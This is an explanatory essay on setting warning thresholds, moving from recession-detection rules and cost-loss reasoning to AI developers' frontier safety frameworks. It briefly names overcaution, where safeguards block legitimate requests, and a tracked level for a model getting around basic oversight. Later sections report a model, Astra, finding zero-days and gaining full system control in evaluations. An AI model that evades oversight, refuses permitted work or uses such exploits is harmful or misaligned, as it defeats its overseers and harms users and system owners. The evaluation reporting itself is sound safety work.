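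Having more data had also raised the probability the algorithm gave to its false alarm. Michaillat tested what would have happened if he had stopped updating it earlier. The classifier chosen in 1978 detected all six later recessions and gave a recession probability of only 42% in the 2024 slowdown. The group of five classifiers chosen in 1985 reached 75%, and the classifier chosen in 1995 reached 100%. The older classifiers had wider gaps between their thresholds, so their probabilities were slow to reach 100% in real recessions but also stayed lower in 2024.

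After the false alarm, the algorithm switched to another classifier and adjusted it. This classifier's indicator had peaked at 0.47 points in the slowdown, above its lower threshold of 0.35, so the algorithm raised that threshold to 0.47, just below the upper one of 0.53. The classifier now shows a 0% chance of recession throughout 2023 and 2024, as Michaillat notes, "by construction". Because the algorithm discards any classifier that has just failed, the current one always has a perfect record. Its chart shows 15 recessions detected and no false alarms, as the old classifier's chart would have done in 2022.

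### Why the earliest warners did worst

Economists often want the rule that would have warned soonest. In Michaillat's tests, the seven methods that chose classifiers for early warning ranked lowest of the 34. The best method chose the single classifier that had been quickest to reach certainty. The table compares them with a method that did well in the slowdown. Lower scores are better.

| What the method selects | Average over the six tests to 2021 | 2022–2025 test | Average over all seven |
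|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest to warn | 5.4 | 23.0 | 7.9 |
| Quickest to reach certainty | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| 15 most accurate | 5.6 | 1.1 | 5.0 |

To warn early, a classifier needs a lower threshold, one just above the highest reading it has given in a quiet period. A slightly worse quiet period will then trigger a false alarm. This probably explains much of the result, and it would apply to early warning in other fields too.

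But the early-warning methods' last place depends heavily on one episode, the slowdown. Before it, they ranked in the middle, ahead of most methods that selected for accuracy or for a wide gap between thresholds. If the economy had gone into a recession in 2024, they might have looked good. Choosing a method by its past tests still means relying on a short record, with seven test periods instead of 15 recessions.

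### One history, two probabilities

The two versions of Michaillat's paper show how much can depend on the way rules are selected. In the July 2025 version, he compared rules by their average delay and by how much their timing varied. For any given average delay, he kept the rule with the steadiest timing, which left 210. He then selected those whose timing errors had a standard deviation below three months, a cut-off he called "admittedly arbitrary". Seven passed, and he averaged their probabilities.

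For May 2025, the average was 71%, because five of the seven had given a signal in the previous two years. In the October 2026 version's test, the probability for the same month was 0%. Both versions used unemployment and vacancy data and chose their rules using the same recessions, those from 1929 to 2021. The results differed because Michaillat built and selected the rules differently.

The 2025 version had also passed out-of-sample tests. Rules chosen using data up to 1984 had detected all four later recessions, with no false alarms up to 2021. Those rules gave an 83% probability of a recession in May 2025, while rules chosen using data up to 1964 gave 25%.

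Michaillat calls his tests "pseudo-out-of-sample" and acknowledges that he already knew the history when he designed the algorithm. Even when the algorithm used no data after 2004, he had chosen unemployment and vacancies knowing that they had performed well in recent recessions. By October 2026 he also knew that no recession had followed the 71% reading. The tests still have some value, because the algorithm could have failed them and did fail one. A stricter test began when the paper was published, because nobody can adjust the rule to fit recessions that have not happened yet. The rule's readings for January to August 2026 were all 0%.

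### Borrowing cases from other countries

If one country has had too few recessions to test a rule, economists can add those of other countries. The studies of currency and banking crises by Edison and by Aldasoro and colleagues pooled countries for this reason. Adding Japan's 11 recessions since 1970 to the 15 American ones gives 26 cases. If these were independent, a perfect record would rule out hit rates below 89%, compared with 82% for the American cases alone.

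Combining records from different countries helps only if the same reading means the same thing in each country, which is not true for the Sahm rule. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data*, found that the rule detected only 4 of the 11 Japanese recessions, because unemployment moves much less in Japan. An economist can set a separate threshold for each country, but then each threshold again depends on one short record.

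Recessions in different countries are not independent either. The Japanese recessions that began in 1973, 1980, 2000 and 2008 each started within about five months of an American one. Counting each pair as two separate successes for a rule overstates the evidence, just as counting near copies of a rule does.

Japan is also the clearest example of overfitting as the number of cases shrinks. Sikand and Zhang ran Michaillat's 2025 method on Japanese data, then reran it on shorter histories.

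| Search used data to | Recessions in those data | Standard deviation of timing errors in those data | Later recessions | False alarms | Average timing in later recessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 2.7 months | 1 | 0 | 0.7 months late |
| 2004 | 8 | 2.4 months | 3 | 1 | 3.9 months early |
| 1994 | 6 | 2.1 months | 5 | 2 | 23.1 months late |

Rules fitted to fewer recessions matched them more closely but did worse afterwards. An economist in 1995 who judged the rules by their fit would have been most confident in the set that would soon be almost two years late.

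The results also changed when Sikand and Zhang left out a single recession, the weak one in 2012 that followed the 2011 earthquake. On average, the rules had detected recessions almost as they began, but without 2012 they were about two months late. The probability of a recession in 2025 fell from nearly 100% to around 80%.

### The bias from studying only collapses

Researchers who want to know what precedes a disaster start by collecting past disasters and looking for what the months before each one had in common. From these cases they can calculate an indicator's hit rate but not its false-alarm rate, because they have left out every case in which the same signs appeared and no disaster followed. An indicator that moved before 90% of disasters is useless if it also moves in 90% of quiet periods.

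Choosing cases this way can create a pattern out of chance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and counts two heads or fewer as a collapse. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, 56 are collapses, and all 56 have a majority of tails after five tosses. A researcher who studied only collapses would conclude that early tails are a perfect warning sign. But the same sign appears in 456 of the other 968 sequences, so the false-alarm rate is 47% and only 11% of warnings are right. The early tails had no influence on the later tosses. They appear before every collapse because the researcher selected sequences with few heads.

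Recession researchers have some protection against rules that give false alarms, because the government publishes unemployment figures in good years and bad. An economist who looked only at recessions would have found that the Sahm indicator reached at least 1.5 points in each, and could have chosen any threshold below that. The economist would have missed that the indicator reached 4 points in 1934, when there was no recession.

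### Do theory and simplicity help?

A theory can limit the search for a rule from the start. Michaillat and Saez chose their two series because they think most recessions start with a fall in demand, which makes employers advertise fewer jobs while unemployment rises. Unemployment and vacancies can rise together when people look for work less efficiently or employers find it harder to fill posts, but their rule does not signal a recession then because it requires vacancies to fall. The theory has held up fairly well. Michaillat found that no rule using unemployment alone could detect all 15 recessions at the right times, and most of the classifiers his algorithm selected used the smaller of the two measurements, as the theory suggests.

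Requiring a rule to be simple also limits the search, and it delays detection only slightly. In the July 2025 version, the simple rule by Michaillat and Saez detected recessions 1.9 months after they began, on average. The fastest of the seven selected rules took 1.5 months, so searching through millions of rules sped up detection by less than two weeks.

But a simple rule can be the best-fitting of many that different economists have tried. Michaillat and Saez list several relatives of the Sahm rule that measure a rise in unemployment in slightly different ways. The investor Jack Schannep used a threshold of 0.4 percentage points, the economists Jan Hatzius and Sven Jari Stehn used 0.35, and Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, used 0.3 in 2006. The research firm BCA uses 0.2 for a version that counts only people who have lost their jobs. Nobody knows how many other rules economists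 tried and dropped. The rule that becomes famous is likely to be one that happened to fit, even if its author tested only one threshold.

Two remedies from statistics did not help much in Michaillat's tests. The methods that chose classifiers with a wide gap between their thresholds ranked 19th to 27th, though such classifiers should cope better with new cases. The single quickest classifier beat averages of 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 classifiers, though averaging several usually beats relying on one. Michaillat suggests that classifiers made from the same two series tend to make the same errors, which averaging can't remove.

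Neither theory nor simplicity prevented the false alarm of 2024, because the slowdown differed from a recession mainly in its starting point. According to Michaillat, there were about two vacancies for each unemployed person in 2022 and about one in 2024, so the labour market went from overheated to normal without becoming weak. Michaillat and Saez had the figures to see this in September 2024. In the same paper, they estimated a 48% chance of recession and a full-employment unemployment rate of 4.4%, above the actual rate of 4.2%, but their recession rule did not use that comparison. A new version could avoid the false alarm by requiring unemployment to be above the full-employment rate, but this would add another setting chosen to fit a single episode.

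## What does a false alarm cost, and where should the threshold be set?

The Sahm rule's false alarm in 2024 did little harm, because no law tied payments to it. If Congress had adopted Sahm's proposal, the government would have sent payments while the economy was still growing. Missing a real recession would have delayed payments that might have saved jobs. The right threshold depends on how the harms of these two errors compare, which can't be determined from an indicator's track record alone.

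### When is a warning worth acting on?

Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss if the event comes and nobody has acted, *e* the share of that loss that acting averts, and *p* the probability of the event. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting costs *C* for certain and leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

Forecasters know a version of this as the cost-loss rule. If *C* is 1, *L* is 100 and *e* is 0.5, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Someone who acts on 100 warnings that are each 2% likely to be right spends 100. On average, the event follows two of them, and acting saves 50 each time, so the savings equal the spending. At any higher probability, the expected savings are greater than the spending. Acting at 3% is therefore sensible, even though about 97 of every 100 precautions will turn out to be unnecessary.

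The first section described an indicator with a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a base rate of 1%, for which 11 out of 12 warnings were false. With the costs above, it is still worth having. Over 1,000 years:

| Policy | Cost of acting | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Act on every warning | 108 | 550 | 658 |
| Act every year | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

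Acting on the warnings cuts the total by about a third, even though it makes the right call in only 900 of the 1,000 years, compared with 990 for never acting. Jordà (2013), in *Assessing the Historical Role of Credit*, cautions that accuracy can mislead in the same way for financial crises, because if a crisis comes in 5% of periods, a forecaster who never predicts one will be right 95% of the time. He argues for judging forecasts by the consequences of acting on them, an idea he traces to the philosopher Charles S. Peirce in 1884.

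The rule is hard to apply because it requires a probability and values for *C* and *L* in the same units. It also treats a loss of 100 as 100 times as bad as a loss of 1, so a person who especially fears large losses would act at a lower probability. The input people most often leave out is *e*. If acting averts only 2% of the loss, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 50%.

### Setting a threshold on the indicator's own scale

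Economists have several ways of choosing a threshold for an indicator that doesn't give a probability, such as an unemployment figure. All of them start from the hit rate, *h*, and the false-alarm rate, *f*.

Kaminsky and Reinhart (1996), in *The Twin Crises*, studied the links between banking crises and currency crises. In later work with Saul Lizondo, they scored indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate:

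noise-to-signal ratio = *f* / *h*.

Random signals give a ratio of 1, and lower is better. The indicator above has a ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. If a stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.5% and the hit rate to 10%, the ratio improves to 0.05, but the indicator misses nine events out of ten. With the same costs as before, the total over 1,000 years rises from 658 to about 956, which is barely better than never acting. Choosing the threshold with the lowest ratio can therefore produce an indicator that almost never gives a warning.

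Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, added the policymaker's preferences. They write θ for the weight on missed cases, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − θ for false alarms. The loss is the weighted sum of the two error rates:

loss = θ(1 − *h*) + (1 − θ)*f*.

A policymaker can always ignore the indicator. Never acting gives a loss of θ, and always acting gives 1 − θ. The indicator is useful only if it beats the better of these:

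usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss.

With equal weights, the lenient threshold has a loss of 0.10 and a usefulness of 0.40. The strict threshold has a usefulness of only about 0.05, so ranking thresholds by usefulness corrects the mistake that comes from ranking them by noise-to-signal ratio.

Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on booms in share and property prices in 18 countries, looking for ones that could identify the booms that led to costly slumps. Even the best two, based on global credit and the global money supply, were useful only to policymakers who cared about missed slumps and false alarms to a similar degree. During the booms of 2005 to 2007, the credit measure gave persistent warnings but the money measure did not.

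The weight θ applies to error rates, not to the number of errors, so it depends on the base rate as well as on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. It can be well below 1 even when a missed case is far worse. In the running example, failing to act before an event causes a loss 49 units greater than acting would have, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 quiet years for every year with the event, so the correct weights are in the ratio 49 to 99, which makes θ about 0.33. At a base rate of 15%, θ would be 0.90. At 0.1%, it would be 0.05, and the usefulness of the indicator would be negative, so a policymaker would do better to ignore it.

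Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed putting the base rate into the formula. Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, replied that this makes the results too sensitive to small changes in the preference parameter, and that policymakers would find the method hard to use. The sensitivity is real, but leaving the base rate out of the formula only hides it inside θ. For a very rare event, whether an indicator is worth using can depend on a base rate that nobody knows well.

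### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed for radar, shows how an indicator performs at every possible threshold. For each threshold, it plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. *Evaluating the Classification of Economic Activity into Recessions and Expansions* (Berge and Jorda, 2011) used this method to compare recession indicators.

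Suppose an index of business activity read −1.5 and −0.6 in two recession months, and −0.8, −0.2 and 0.3 in three months of expansion.

| Signal a recession when the index is below | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| −0.7 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| −0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The area under the curve sums up the indicator's performance in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen recession month has a worse reading than a randomly chosen expansion month. There are six such pairs here, and the recession month has the worse reading in five, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83. A useless indicator scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

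The area measures how well the indicator separates the two groups, but the threshold still depends on costs. Lowering the bar for a warning is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point on the false-alarm rate adds at least

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × *C* / (*eL* − *C*)

percentage points to the hit rate, where *b* is the base rate. This is Jordà's condition for the best threshold, rewritten in the terms of the cost-loss rule. In the running example it comes to about 2 points at a base rate of 1% and about 0.1 points at 15%. For rare events, only the part of the curve with few false alarms matters much, so an indicator with a larger total area can still be the worse choice.

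Jordà (2010) uses a bet to explain the choice of threshold. Someone earns a dollar for every month they classify correctly and loses a dollar for every mistake. About 16% of months since the Second World War have been in recession, so a person who always says "expansion" earns an average of 68 cents a month. A person who calls a recession whenever the Chicago Fed National Activity Index is below −0.72 earns close to the full dollar. The bet treats false alarms and missed recessions as equally bad, and Jordà notes that a policymaker for whom one is worse should use a different threshold, as should a factory manager or someone buying a car. Even with equal weights, the threshold is uncertain, since Econbrowser's *Receiver operating characteristics curve* gives −0.82 for the same index, apparently from an earlier draft of the research.

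An indicator that scores well in one period may score poorly in another. Jordà's 2013 paper tested whether the growth of private credit could separate recessions that came with a financial crisis from ordinary ones. The area under the curve was 0.82 for recessions after the Second World War but 0.54 for those before it, barely better than chance.

All of these methods choose the threshold from past events, so they can overfit in the ways the last section described. If a model produces a probability, *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* (2015) recommends setting the threshold from the policymaker's preferences alone, as *C*/(*eL*) does, which avoids part of this problem. In the paper's tests, this made thresholds more stable and did not worsen performance on new data. It is also the only one of these approaches that can work for AI catastrophes, for which *h* is undefined,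 but someone still has to estimate the probability without a record to check it against.

### Why a rule with no false alarms comes too late

Economists who design recession rules usually try to avoid all false alarms. Employ America argued in August 2024 that this was the wrong aim for the Federal Reserve, because such a rule gives a signal only once the evidence is overwhelming, which is too late for a central bank to prevent the recession. For preventing recessions, it preferred an indicator that gives some false alarms.

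Under the cost-loss rule, an early warning that is usually wrong can be more worth acting on than a late one that is usually right. Waiting raises *p*, the probability that the warning is right, because evidence accumulates, but it often lowers *e*, the share of the loss that acting can avert. Suppose the possible loss is 100 and acting costs 1. If an early warning is right 10% of the time and acting can avert half the loss, acting saves 5 on average, which is more than it costs. If a late warning is right 90% of the time but acting can avert only 1% of the loss, acting saves 0.9 on average, which is less than it costs.

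This argument is strongest when the response does little harm and can be reversed. The Federal Reserve can raise interest rates again if it cuts them too soon. Employ America thought the slowdown in hiring and the fall in inflation justified a cut that September, whether or not a recession had begun.

### Do repeated false alarms destroy trust?

The opposing argument is that the calculation leaves out part of the harm a false alarm does. If people stop listening, the next warning averts less of the loss. Suppose that after several false alarms, half of those who would have responded no longer do. In the running example, *e* then falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the threshold doubles to 4%.

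Tornado warnings in the United States can be used to test whether false alarms do harm, because about three-quarters of them are false and the rate varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that those striking areas with higher false alarm rates killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths.

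Surveys have produced different results. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents overestimated how accurate warnings were and had little idea how often warnings in their own county were false. The county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether they took shelter.

The deaths are stronger evidence than the survey answers, since people may misreport what they do in an emergency. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that a statistical model does not capture. The studies suggest that false alarms can weaken the response without making warnings worthless. Sheltering from a tornado takes only a few minutes, so people can tolerate many false alarms. They might be less patient with warnings if responding to each one took months.

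Officials also consider their own reputations. Alessi and Detken believed most central bankers put more weight on avoiding false alarms than missed cases. A central banker who ends a boom because of a false alarm faces public anger, and may face the same anger after a correct alarm because nobody sees the crash that would have followed. A central banker who misses the warning can still cut rates and lend to banks after the crash. AI developers face the same risk of anger when they act on an alarm, but if they miss a warning and the harm is irreversible, they may have no equivalent remedy.

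### Who pays for a needless alarm about AI?

A false alarm might lead an AI developer to hold back or restrict the use of a model that would have caused no serious harm. Different people bear the resulting losses.

| Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| The model arrives later | People who would have benefited from it, and the developer's investors |
| Safeguards block legitimate requests | Biologists, security researchers and others with a good reason to ask |
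| Rivals catch up or move ahead | The developer, and also the public if the rivals are less careful |
| Later warnings lose credibility | Whoever gives the next warning, and the people it might have protected |

The harm from a needless delay could be large. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a needless delay would lead to deaths too. He also argued that building AI too fast would be reckless.

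A developer bears much of *C* but would bear only part of *L*, since most victims of a catastrophe would be outside the company. If it bore all of *C* and a tenth of *L*, its threshold in the running example would be 20%, compared with 2% for society as a whole. The company therefore has a reason not to declare a threshold reached.

Competition also reduces *e*, the share of the loss that acting averts, because when one developer pauses, the others can still build the dangerous model. Fudan University summarised a report which concluded that a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than one that laboratories in several countries observed together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone and asks the US government to support work on tools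 for slowing down together. Coordination would lower the cost of an alarm, because nobody would fall behind a rival by pausing, and would also increase *e*. Both changes would lower the threshold at which acting makes sense.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently showed what a developer gives up by being cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees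 to projects such as alignment. Current users kept access to its existing models.

The delay was a precaution, not a response to a tripwire. Anthropic wanted better alignment and security before training the next generation. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. OpenAI's pause in training earlier that year did follow a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's delay therefore belongs in none of the four cells of the warning table, and it is not a false alarm even if no catastrophe follows.

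*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This gives some idea of what a company could lose by acting on a warning.

The benefit is harder to estimate. Anthropic had postponed one training run without stopping the rest of its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median delay of only two to three days, or about ten hours for each week the run was postponed. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

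The group expected another measure in the same essay to have a larger effect. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. In the model, if the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposed for legislation would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both analyses rely on the same model, their broad agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

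Anthropic's stated aim was better security and alignment, and the value of the delay depends mostly on how much the company improves both by January, which the forecast does not measure. A model that thieves can't steal is safer whenever it arrives. Six weeks would be a lot to give up if the only benefit were a postponement of two or three days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related point to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, and called for predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

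### Does an enormous loss justify any alarm?

As the possible loss *L* grows, the threshold *C*/(*eL*) approaches zero. If that loss is human extinction, any warning, however unreliable, may seem to justify any response.

The first difficulty is that this argument makes the warning irrelevant. If a tiny probability is enough to justify acting, then acting was already justified before anyone consulted an indicator. In Alessi and Detken's terms, θ is so close to 1 that always acting is better than following any realistic indicator. The argument may still be right, but then it supports a permanent precaution, which a tripwire would only delay.

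A large loss also can't justify a response that doesn't work, because the benefit depends on *eL*, and *e* can be close to zero or even negative. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may make a catastrophe more likely, and a larger *L* then makes the pause a worse idea. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

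Critics of Anthropic dispute this estimate of *e*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. Lifland also favours a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China over an international slowdown. Amodei agrees with both that the possible loss is very large, but disagrees with them about how much of it each response would avert and what a pause would cost.

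Very small thresholds are also impossible to apply with any confidence. If *C* is 1, *e* is 0.5 and *L* is a million, the threshold is two in a million. The rule then requires action at a risk of ten in a million but not at one in a million, and no test of an AI model can distinguish the two. An enormous loss is a good reason to take easy precautions that clearly help. But a larger *L* does not remove the need to estimate *e* when a response is burdensome and its effects are uncertain.

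### Responding in steps

Much of the cost of a false alarm comes from having only one response, which has to be strong enough for the worst case. A graded system starts with cheap measures and keeps the expensive ones for stronger evidence. The figures below are invented and assume a possible loss of 100.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss averted | Best choice when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
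| None | 0 | 0% | Below 0.5% |
| Closer monitoring | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% to 3% |
| Stronger safeguards | 1 | 50% | 3% to 22.5% |
| Full pause | 10 | 90% | Above 22.5% |

Each boundary comes from applying the cost-loss rule to the next step up. Moving from monitoring to safeguards costs an extra 0.9 and averts another 30% of the loss, so it is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 0.9/30, or 3%.

A developer that could only pause or do nothing would pause at 11%. At 5% it would do nothing and face an expected loss of 5, while a developer with all four options would strengthen its safeguards and face a total expected loss of 3.5. At 15%, the first developer would pause and the second would still strengthen its safeguards. If that warning turned out to be false, the second developer would have lost 1, compared with 10 for the first.

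Sahm's proposal could use the same approach, with the government increasing payments gradually as the evidence became stronger instead of sending out either the full payments or none. The two-threshold rule by Michaillat and Saez looks suited to this, but Employ America pointed out that the percentages it produces are not ordinary probabilities. The rule gives a 0% chance of recession at its lower threshold, although in the data since 1960, every rise past that level until 2024 accompanied a recession. Anyone who put such a percentage straight into the cost-loss rule could respond too late.

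AI developers can use an alert threshold as an early step that triggers extra testing and work on safeguards. These cost far less than a pause and remain useful even if the alarm is false. More testing also improves the estimate of *p* before the developer has to make an expensive decision. The approach fails if a model improves so quickly that it passes several steps between assessments, or if the safeguards for the next step take longer to build than the warning allows.

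## How do AI developers decide that a dangerous capability has been reached?

AI developers describe their thresholds in policy documents, which they revise often. As of late 2026, the latest published versions were Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026), Anthropic's version 3.4 (July 2026) and OpenAI's version 2 (April 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise its framework, but it still applied the 2025 thresholds in September.

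All three developers describe dangerous abilities mostly in words, so someone has to decide whether a model's test results fit the description.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on capability thresholds called critical capability levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The framework has critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the weapons level if its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, but no test measures that added harm directly.

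Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. Of the two so far, one covers the same weapons as the critical level, and the other covers a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to use what it can discover about its own situation.

Google uses early warning evaluations, tests based on specific threat scenarios, to estimate how close a model is to each level. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power to approximate the systems people are likely to build with it. For critical levels only, Google also sets an alert threshold to catch models that could pass the critical level before the next assessment.

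Setting an alert threshold would be simple arithmetic if testers could measure ability on a single scale. Suppose that the critical level is a score of 80 and that models gain at most 15 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 65 is low enough, because a model that scores 64 at one assessment can score at most 79 at the next. If progress speeds up to 30 points between assessments, the same model could reach 94 without warning. Google would have to lower the alert threshold to 50 or test twice as often, and its framework allows for both.

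In practice nobody knows either number. The framework gives no scores for alert thresholds, which can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. The testing interval is also less definite than it used to be. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). Google now runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and another if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. This concentrates testing where it is most useful, but the lack of a fixed interval makes it harder to say how much progress the alert threshold has to allow for.

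Anthropic had trouble with the same calculation. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. It dropped the figure in October 2024. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

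When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible, because a threshold that is too low would keep causing false alarms. But Michaillat's algorithm kept its perfect record in a similar way, through a threshold adjustment after the false alarm of 2024. Outsiders can't count Google's false alarms unless the company publishes its old thresholds along with the new ones.

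### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

| | High | Critical |
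|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
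| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Response | Adequate safeguards before release, and security controls during development | Adequate safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified what they are |

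OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every new frontier model it plans to release. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a given capability level. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. If the scores are low, the group can conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. It then weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

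So scores matter most at the start of the process. OpenAI investigates a high score further but may stop after a low one, so it is more likely to correct a false alarm than a missed case. It partly makes up for this by treating the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI followed these steps in August and September 2026 with Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The threat scenario is an attack on military or industrial systems through zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. One way for a model to reach the threshold is to find and exploit such flaws "in many hardened [strongly defended] real-world critical systems without human intervention".

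On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes the further evidence.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But known flaws are only a proxy for unknown ones, and OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen the test's answers during training. It therefore built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On the new test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

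A test with 20 items gives only a rough score. If a model exploited 15 of the 20 flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 51% to 91%. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which is more informative than any score because it could not have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts then led assessments on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. In one, opening a file in the browser let Astra run commands on the computer. In another, Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of the operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

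OpenAI reached this conclusion without naming a score on either benchmark that would have been enough, and parts of the threshold are hard to turn into a score. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" critical systems, and tests led by humans can't easily show that a model needs no human intervention. The conclusion was still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems like these are among the best-defended software in wide use, and a model that can break into them can probably break into weaker systems. Another evaluator could have required more targets, or could have declared the threshold reached in early August out of caution.

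### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Cyberattack capabilities are easier to judge, because an attack that works in a test environment is direct evidence of the capability. Testers can't build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's advice was good enough, so they rely on proxies.

Anthropic's original policy consisted of tripwires. GovAI notes that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming the deciding tests in advance and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

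When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it reported that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as an example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

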